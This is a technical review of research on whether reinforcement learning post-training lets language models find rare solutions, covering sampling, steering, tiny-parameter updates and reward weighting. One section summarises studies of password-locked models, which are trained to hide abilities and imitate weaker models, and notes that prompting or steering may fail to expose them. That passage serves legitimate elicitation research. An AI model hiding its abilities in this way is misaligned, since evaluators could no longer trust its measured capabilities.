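SpannerSampling then estimates the weights from the rewards so far and uses the estimates to filter new samples. It accepts a sample with a probability that rises exponentially with the predicted reward, but ignores a prediction when the spanner contains too little information about it. It requests rewards for the accepted samples, updates the weights and repeats.

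The filtering is essential. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs either many rewards or a lot of computation if it explores only by sampling directly from models in their simplified class. The proof assumes a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

SpannerSampling reduces the number of reward evaluations, but not the number of samples drawn from the model. With a coefficient of 10,000, each answer from the finished procedure may still take tens of thousands of draws from the starting model. This tradeoff makes sense when every reward requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's judgement, but not for mathematics with an automatic checker, where generating a solution usually takes more computation than checking it. The assumption about features is also hard to satisfy, because nobody has a short list of features that separates correct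 proofs of a hard theorem from incorrect ones.

### Exploring one step at a time

Exploring step by step can also reduce the number of samples needed. The token-level coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the desired model's probability to the starting model's for any single next token, given the text so far. If the desired model makes each of 20 choices twice as likely as the starting model does, the token-level coefficient is 2, while the coefficient for whole responses is 2²⁰, or about a million.

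A multi-turn version of SpannerSampling takes advantage of this. It works backwards from the last step, collecting informative partial responses and learning which next steps lead to high rewards. Because it can restart from any partial response, it never has to get all 20 choices right in one attempt. A step can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the value of a partial response to be predictable from its features. Being able to predict the reward of a complete response does not ensure this. For a proof, this requirement means being able to judge from the first few lines whether the rest is likely to work.

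*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) found a similar divide for policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. It studied models in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct response. If the base model produces that response with probability α, the number of rewards needed to make it reliable grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than uniform guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. If a checker scores the text after every token, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

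They also object that Chen and colleagues' results explain success with many samples, whereas reinforcement learning is supposed to produce success with one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to work.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested how starting probability affects learning. They rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned to. This doesn't establish a threshold between the two figures, because the models differ in other ways and 500 attempts at 0.5% would include at least one success 92% of the time.

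Clay and colleagues report that models could learn even from a negligible starting probability when the reward gave credit for partial success. For the quotation, an output earned more credit the fewer edits it needed to match the target. Computing this reward requires knowing the target, so the experiment shows that detailed feedback can make up for a low starting probability, but not that a model can find an unknown solution this way.

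Good coverage at the start may also disappear during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the expected number of attempts needed to get a best possible response, averaged over prompts. It constructs an example where the base model needs at most six attempts, but REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, makes the best response exponentially unlikely even as the average reward rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps, and a KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. Repeatedly replacing the base model in that penalty with the latest trained version does help, because each round then stays close to a model that still produces good responses.

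Their construction uses a single prompt and exact gradients, and it depends on responses that receive partial rewards. With a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, exact gradient steps on one problem always raise its success probability. RLVR trains on many problems with the same parameters and estimates its gradients from a few samples, so it has no such guarantee.

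## Bringing rare solutions out with little or no training

When a slight intervention makes a model solve a problem it almost always failed before, people often conclude that the model already had the ability. They reason that hard problems take a lot of knowledge and a slight intervention supplies very little, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. This argument depends on how much the intervention supplies, which can be more than it seems. Even if the knowledge was there, the model may not have been producing solutions often enough for anyone to observe.

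### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents power sampling, a method that needs no training and no verifier. Karan and Du reasoned that if reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, moving probability towards outputs the model already favours, then a better sampling method should achieve the same thing. Power sampling aims to draw each complete trajectory y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the model's own probability for y and α is greater than 1. At α = 4, a trajectory that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

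This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer starts with token A (probability 0.4) or token B (probability 0.6). A has only one possible continuation, while B has six equally likely ones, so each complete text starting with B has probability 0.1. At α = 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, the two methods give these weights:

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of A |
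|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006 | 98% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 16% |

Lowering the temperature favours B because B is the more likely token, while power sampling favours A because A leads to the most likely complete text. Karan and Du argue that power sampling helps with reasoning, where a likely token may lead only to unlikely continuations. But if A leads to a wrong answer and all six texts that begin with B are right, power sampling cuts the success rate from 60% to 2%.

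Power sampling can in principle make a very rare solution common. Suppose one correct text has probability 1 in 10,000, and a million wrong texts share the rest equally, with about one in a million each. Raised to the power α = 4, the correct text has weight 10⁻¹⁶ and the wrong ones have a combined weight of 10⁻¹⁸, so the model succeeds 99% of the time. If one wrong text instead has probability 1 in 1,000, its weight is 10⁻¹², and the success rate falls back to 1 in 10,000. The method therefore fails when a wrong text is more probable than the correct one, which is often the case on hard problems.

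It also works against solutions that can be worded in many ways. If a method has total probability m, spread evenly over n wordings, its weight is

n × (m/n)^α = m^α / n^(α−1)

At α = 4, a method with ten times as many wordings gets a thousandth of the weight.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because turning the weights into probabilities would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two weights:

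1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The software replaces the current text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]). Here q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
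4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The q terms correct for the model proposing some texts more often than others. If the model rewrote at temperature 1, the software would accept every text more likely than the current one, and would accept a text half as likely with probability 1/8. With enough rounds, the outputs would follow the target distribution.

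Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the HumanEval programming problems. They trained the GRPO models only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
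| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, but most of this came from low temperature. Power sampling closed 61% of the remaining gap between the low-temperature score and GRPO's for one model, and 70% for the other. The Phi results are weaker evidence because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

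On MATH-500, power sampling also had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1, so it didn't reduce the variety of answers as much. But to produce a text of T tokens in blocks of B tokens, with N rounds per block, it generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. That is 8.84 times as many for the average answer of 679 tokens, and about 40 times as many for an answer at the 3,072-token limit. Karan and Du compare the compute used on MATH-500 to that of one pass of GRPO training over a data set of the same size. However, power sampling needs the extra compute for every new question, while training is done only once.

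### When sharpening reaches its target

Later methods target the same distribution with less computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) samples continuations of each candidate token to estimate how likely the token's best continuations are. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends a set of partial texts in parallel and regularly replaces low-weight ones with copies of high-weight ones. It matched or beat the original procedure in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

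Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such methods don't reach their target distribution. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 partial texts, the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and all the final texts came from six distinct beginnings. They then tried a much simpler search, which generates 16 texts at low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. The gains seem to come from searching for likely texts, whether or not the search follows p^α.

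Talwar and colleagues tested the target distribution directly by fine-tuning models to match it. This worked best on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already received further training. Its MATH-500 score rose to 78.4%, compared with 75.4% at low temperature. The base version collapsed into very short outputs.

The target favors short outputs. Suppose that each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by 1.2 and divides the probability of each one by 1.2. Under ordinary sampling, the two effects cancel. At α = 4, each extra token still multiplies the number of texts by 1.2 but divides the weight of each one by 1.2⁴, so texts that are 100 tokens longer have a total weight 1.2³⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴, times smaller. Karan and Du's outputs were slightly longer than the base model's, which is consistent with their procedure stopping well before it reaches its target.

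*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared two rewards using the same reinforcement learning procedure. The sharpening reward was the log-probability of a text under the starting model, and the correctness reward was 1 for a correct answer. All three starting models had received further training after pretraining. With the sharpening reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 38.2% to a peak of 40.9%, then fell to 1.9% by the end of training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score rose from 58.3% to 63.5%, then fell to 19.6%. With the correctness reward, the two models finished at 51.5% and 66.9%.

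The collapse again came from short outputs. When Mittal and colleagues scored all texts at a fixed length, so that ending early gave no advantage, sharpening left the Llama model at 44.5%. The models kept getting better at producing likely texts throughout the collapsing runs, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimizer.

Sharpening favours texts to which the model already gives high probability. A correctness reward adds information about which texts are correct, so it favours every correct text over the incorrect ones, even if the correct text was very unlikely to begin with.

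On the easier tests, sampling methods did better than sharpening by training. With beam search, a standard search for the most likely text, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 69.2% on MATH-500, higher than it scored after training with a correctness reward. On AIME 2024, however, power sampling lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's score from 29.5% to 27.6%, while training with the correctness reward raised it to 40.9%.

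Mittal and colleagues' power-sampling scores at α = 4 probably understate the method. At α = 1, power sampling targets the starting model's own distribution, so it should have matched that model's score of 29.5%, but it scored 22.4% in their tests. On AIME 2025, it scored 16.0% instead of 27.6%. Their software or settings therefore seem to have lowered the scores by several points even without sharpening.

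In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent gain on AIME. They tested power sampling on the base models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Power sampling did not clearly beat always choosing the most likely token, and it scored about 6 to 14 points below RL-trained versions of the models. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three models. This is much less than in Karan and Du's tests, partly because Zhang and colleagues used sampling at temperature 0.6 as their baseline, which is stronger than ordinary sampling.

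Mild sharpening looks more promising for rare solutions. Talwar and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards α = 1.5 increased its pass@k at large k, but training towards α = 4 reduced it. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct towards α = 1.25 without any reward for correctness, and its pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 45.6% to 62.2%. That test has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Mild sharpening may reduce careless mistakes without removing the less common approaches. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that choosing the best α for each problem works better than any fixed α.

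### Borrowing choices from a trained model

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which of a trained model's choices account for its gains. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers using both the base model and the trained one. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

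However, the base model did not write the rest of the solution unaided. The joint answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of which were chosen by another model that had read the problem and everything written so far. Selecting one correct trajectory from 10,000 takes only 13.3 bits, and 250 choices can easily carry more. Two models can also agree on most tokens even if only one of them can solve the problem, because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens. The experiment shows that the useful changes are concentrated in a few places, but it doesn't show that the base model would ever have made them on its own.

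A fixed opening word is a cleaner test, because it is the same for every problem and so can't contain hints about any of them. The trained model usually began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with this word, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, about 35% of the trained model's gain. But "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6%, and separate runs of the unchanged base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%. The opening probably helps, but the 35% is a rough estimate.

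The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a simple rule lowered its accuracy to 4.5%, so pausing at the right moment seems to matter a lot. In the successful joint answers examined most closely, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words, such as different wordings, and only 2% were opening or pause words.

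The joint answers also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, they solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, although the advantage over the base model could be due to chance. A model could apparently gain most of the accuracy while losing less variety than it does under GRPO.

### Steering with a trained model

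Steering changes a model's internal states rather than its tokens. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) used steering to test whether training teaches a model new kinds of reasoning steps or only when to use the ones it already has. The study covered nine pairs of base and reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

First, they used a small neural network to sort the reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 categories, based on the models' internal activity. For each category, they then learned a vector that, when added to the base model's internal state, makes that model more likely to write that kind of sentence. While the base model worked on a problem, they ran the reasoning model on the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add,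 and the base model wrote the token.

This steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gain on three mathematics tests for the four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but about 11% for four models trained by distillation. Two of the pairs started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Steering raised that model's MATH-500 score from 61% to 82% when the guide was an RL-trained model that scored 96%, but only to 66% when the guide was a distilled model that scored 97.5%.

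Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation adds new ones. Their controls suggest that the vectors matter. For two of the RL-trained models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on two of the tests. Choosing the category at random recovered 20% to 28%, and random vectors made the base model worse than no steering. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that their method failed to find the right vectors.

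They also argue, less convincingly, that a handful of vectors carries too little information to give away answers. Each choice among 15 categories can carry up to 3.9 bits, so an answer with 60 steered tokens could receive over 200 bits from a model that can solve the problem, again far more than 13.3 bits. The base model could clearly carry out many of the steps once something prompted them, but it might never have put them in the right order without help.

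### Updates of a few bytes

Another way to limit what an intervention supplies is to limit how much training can change. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Even its smallest setting trains about 2.5 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a version that can train a single number. It changes each weight matrix W to

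W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions of W, and the matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. All the weight matrices can share these numbers, so training thirteen of them can change weights throughout the model.

Training just 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Fine-tuning the same numbers of parameters on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions make the model learn many irrelevant details of wording, whereas a pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it relevant.

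Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, or about 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 training problems. That is too little to store the answers, let alone knowledge of arithmetic. This is the best evidence in this section that the knowledge behind an improvement was already in the weights.

The 13-parameter result is weaker evidence about rare solutions, because the model could already solve most of the GSM8K problems. Under a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training with 13 parameters. Much of the gain in the first set-up may therefore have come from learning the expected answer format. The model had also been trained beyond its base version before the experiment, so the result doesn't show what the base model could do.

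Harder tests required training more parameters. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about two-thirds of the gain from training all its weights. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, training 196 parameters gave 29% of the gain from full training, and training 392 gave 70%. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models on GSM8K, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems.

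Ordinary reinforcement learning changes far more than 13 numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that it changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in the models compared. Even 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, so the information argument doesn't apply. Some of the other weights may also have changed, but by too little to register at 16-bit precision.

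A small update can also reorganise how a model works. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier tokens) that became important for reasoning only after further training. They found such heads after both distillation and GRPO. Under GRPO, relatively few heads took on new roles, and many of these lost them later in training. The heads existed before training, but their role in solving problems was new. This counts against the view that training only changes when a model uses old mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the starting model was unable to find the same solutions another way.

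### Rewards that say nothing about correctness

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the information argument in an extreme form by rewarding answers at random. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model.

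Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math but did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math often writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even when it can't run the code. Its answers were more often correct when it did this, and training made it write code more often, even with random rewards. They attribute the increase to GRPO's clipping rule, which can favour behaviour that is already likely. Training sharpened the model, which helped in this case because the approach the model already used most was a good one.

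Contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found signs that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems, so training with random rewards may have made it easier for the model to recall memorised answers. The paper also found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Whatever the random rewards brought out was already in Qwen2.5, but it may have been the answers to particular problems rather than a method for solving new ones.

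### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to use an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover it fully, and could also unlock abilities hidden behind other passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

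Later work made the abilities harder to recover. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) hid them with a method that disrupts the model's internal states when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could still bring them out, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked. Failing to bring out an ability, especially with only prompts or steering, is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

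These studies show that a small intervention can often reveal an ability that is already present. The argument about reinforcement learning depends on the converse, that if a small intervention produces an ability, the ability was already present. Testing this requires trying the same interventions on models known to lack the ability. Password-locking also uses a small amount of training to hide an ability that remains intact, whereas a solution that a base model finds once in 10,000 attempts may never have been easy for it to produce.

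### What has to be present

A small change can have a large effect without adding much knowledge. In the earlier example of a solution with 41 choices, the model could already make every choice, and a modest improvement at each one made the complete solution common.

But the weights can also contain knowledge that the model uses too rarely, if ever, for anyone to observe. A 208-bit key can unlock an encrypted file of any size, and nobody could find the contents by guessing keys, even though they were in the file from the start. In the same way, 13 well-chosen numbers might unlock behaviour that would not appear in any practical number of samples from the original model. That behaviour would be new relative to the sampling budget, even though the knowledge behind it came from pretraining.

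Most of these experiments don't measure how rare the solutions were originally. Zhang and colleagues, for example, examined 19 AIME problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts and that the two models together solved at least once. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%. To learn about solutions that appear once in 10,000 attempts, researchers would first need tens of thousands of samples per problem, on problems written after the model's pretraining. They could then try the same intervention on every problem, such as a fixed opening or a single steering vector, so that the intervention can't supply the answers.

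## What a reinforcement learning update does to a rare solution

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails, so it rarely learns from a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts (p = 1/10,000). By the formula for pass@k, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 8 this is about 0.0008, so the first success takes about 1,250 groups on average. A training run that samples ten of these groups makes 80 attempts and has a 99.2% chance of missing the solution. For N = 64, about one group in 157 contains a success, but each group uses eight times as many attempts, so the number of attempts per success hardly changes.

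A rare success gets a large weight in the update. In a group of eight attempts with one correct, the correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38.

At such low success rates, most of the attempts that even a good verifier rewards may be wrong. If it accepts one wrong attempt in 1,000, about ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are wrong, and training reinforces whatever led the verifier to accept them.

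### The best model under a KL penalty

Suppose for now that training could find the best possible model. With a KL penalty of strength β, reinforcement learning looks for the distribution π that maximises

E_π[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and π₀ is the starting model. The best distribution multiplies each trajectory's probability by an exponential function of its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

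Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the best distribution, solve the formula for π₀ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero when π equals π*.

If correct trajectories get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, this multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). A success rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999, so reaching even odds takes β = 1/ln 9,999, or about 0.11. With β = 0.2, the best model would still succeed only 1.5% of the time. With β = 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* uses, it would succeed almost every time. At that setting, even a solution with a probability of one in 72 billion would reach even odds, although no training run would sample it. A penalty of this size therefore does little to stop a rare solution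 from becoming common, and the harder part is sampling it during training.

The formula is mathematically pure reweighting, because it multiplies existing probabilities and leaves the ratios between correct trajectories unchanged. This doesn't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because one can describe any change to a softmax model as multiplying its probabilities. The formula also gives only the end point, while a real training run must reach it from p = 1/10,000 using the trajectories it samples.

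### How fast a rare success grows

The simplest model of that climb has one adjustable number, θ, and two outcomes, success and failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A small change in θ changes p at the rate dp/dθ = p(1 − p). Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which here is p, so gradient ascent also moves θ at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

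where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. One factor of p comes from how seldom the model succeeds. The other comes from softmax, which hardly changes the probability of a very unlikely outcome when its score moves a little.

While p is small, dp/dt is close to p², so 1/p falls by about one per unit of time. Starting from 1/10,000, p takes about 10,000 units of time to reach one half, and nine-tenths of that time is spent getting to 1/1,000. Accuracy would stay almost flat for most of the run and then rise suddenly.

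If training maximises ln p instead, θ moves at the rate (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p, which gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

At first p grows exponentially, so the time it takes to reach one half depends on ln(1/p) rather than 1/p, where p is the starting value. Starting from 1/10,000, it takes about 10 units of time.

GRPO lies between the two. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, list the weight that each algorithm gives to a problem, assuming an unlimited number of samples. The weight is 1 for expected reward, 1/p for log-likelihood and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the two-outcome model, GRPO's weight leads to an escape time of about 2/√p:

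| Starting success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 108 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 15 |

The table gives the time to reach a success rate of one half. A higher learning rate would shorten all the times in a column by the same factor, so the growth down each column matters more than the differences across a row.

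### Training for log-likelihood

*Reinforcement learning on ln p* is the idea behind MaxRL, a method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper starts from the series

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, maximizing ln p is equivalent to maximizing the sum of pass@k over all k, with each term weighted by 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter for rare solutions because pass@1 is close to zero, while pass@k at large k may not be.

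The paper also proves that the gradient of ln p is an average over successful trajectories only. To estimate it, one can add up the gradients of the successes in a group and divide by the number of successes, whereas the ordinary method divides by the number of attempts. In practice, this means changing one line of code, so that the advantage of an attempt is

(reward − mean reward) / mean reward

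For a group of 16 attempts, the two methods compare as follows:

| Correct attempts | GRPO, correct / wrong | MaxRL, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 3.87 / −0.26 | 15 / −1 |
| 8 of 16 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.26 / −3.87 | 0.07 / −1 |

MaxRL thus learns more from a rare success and less from a problem that the model has nearly mastered.

But a group of limited size can't deliver the full speed of log-likelihood. With N attempts per group, the practical version of MaxRL keeps N − 1 terms of the series, and its weight on a problem is

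[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹] / p

When p is very small, this is close to N − 1. With 16 attempts, the weight at p = 1/10,000 is therefore about 15 instead of 10,000, and the escape time in the two-outcome model is about 670 instead of 10. The same limit reduces GRPO's weight from 100 to about 3.9 in groups of 16, which makes its escape time about 2,600. MaxRL would still be about four times as fast as GRPO, but like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

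According to the paper, MaxRL did better than GRPO and a plain expected-reward method on every model and task it tried. With a perfect verifier, MaxRL made repeated sampling up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO did, but the gain may be small in other settings. In the SQL experiment by Moussa and colleagues, training with MaxRL barely changed the share of questions solved within 128 attempts.

Sheng and colleagues used MaxRL to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 1,000 steps. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy started near zero and rose steeply. Averaged over values of k from 1 to 32, pass@k ended about 72 percentage points above the base model's. This doesn't show that MaxRL can rescue a solution with p = 1/10,000, because a base model with near-zero accuracy may still succeed once in a few hundred attempts.

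They then asked what takes up the effort in such a run. They saved every attempt, right or wrong, and trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them all in their original order, without any rewards. The copy's learning curve was nearly the same as the original run's. Another copy, trained repeatedly on only the attempts from the last of the 1,000 steps, came within one percentage point of the final model on three test sets. A smaller model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, needed the attempts from the last 50 steps to get that close on grade-school mathematics.

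Sheng and colleagues take this to mean that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution to sample from, and comparatively little into learning from the samples. The two-outcome model suggests the same, since p stays near its starting value for most of training. But the last step's attempts came from a model that 1,000 steps of training had already improved, so imitating them is a form of distillation. Someone with only the base model would have no such attempts to imitate.

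### How success on one problem affects another

The two-outcome model treats each problem as if it had its own parameter. In a real model, all problems share the same parameters. After an update on trajectory a with advantage A, the log-probability of another trajectory b changes by approximately

η × A × (∇ ln P(a) · ∇ ln P(b))

where η is the learning rate and each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the parameters. The product of the gradients is positive if changes that make a more likely also tend to make b more likely.

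Suppose a run divides its time equally among 1,000 problems, each with p = 1/10,000. If each problem had its own θ, it would get a thousandth of the training and take 1,000 times as long to escape as it would if trained alone. If all the problems shared one θ, a success on any of them would help with the others, and they would all escape together, as fast as one problem trained alone.

Sharing can also do harm. If the model usually succeeds with a common approach, rewarding those successes can make a rarer approach less likely, even on problems that only the rarer approach solves.

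### The key and the hammer

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) observed both effects in an artificial world where they controlled how rare the right action was. Obstacles block the way out of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. For example, a locked chest comes with a key and a hammer. Normally, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key gives the same message whether or not the lock has changed, so the player has to decide when to stop trying the key.

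If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures of the key, is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

This comes to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one try left, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds about 0.44, which happens after two failures.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated 9 million games with a scripted player and trained small GPT models on them from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters. The scripted player switched tools with probability π(k), and the models learned to switch at nearly the same rates, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO then changed these figures to 10% and 77%. Both changes were towards the better choice, even though the key wins most games, which might have led the training to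 favour it in both cases.

In the next experiment, they made early switching rare by replacing most of the games with games by a player who keeps using the key until it is too late. In seven versions of the data, the switch after two failures appeared at rates from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. At each rate, they ran GRPO 30 times, using ten base models and groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts. Each run made 102,400 attempts in total on nine rules, each of which pairs an obstacle with its usual tool. They counted a run as taking off if the probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the nine rules.

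Of the 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the data, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of the 90 runs did. Training also reduced these models' small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

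Which runs took off looked like chance at first, but a single number predicted it well. For each problem in a run, the researchers calculated the chance q that one attempt by the base model would switch in time and win. The expected number of successful groups is then the sum, over all groups in the run, of

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

which is the formula from the start of this section. In 400 runs, about one in ten took off when the expected number was 10, half did at about 35, and nine in ten did at about 80.

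This count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. If q is 1%, then 256 attempts in one group give 0.92 successful groups on average, because several successes often fall in that one group. The same attempts split into 64 groups of four give about 2.5. With the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. For a solution with p = 1/10,000, two successes almost never fall in the same group at any practical size, so group size would matter much less.

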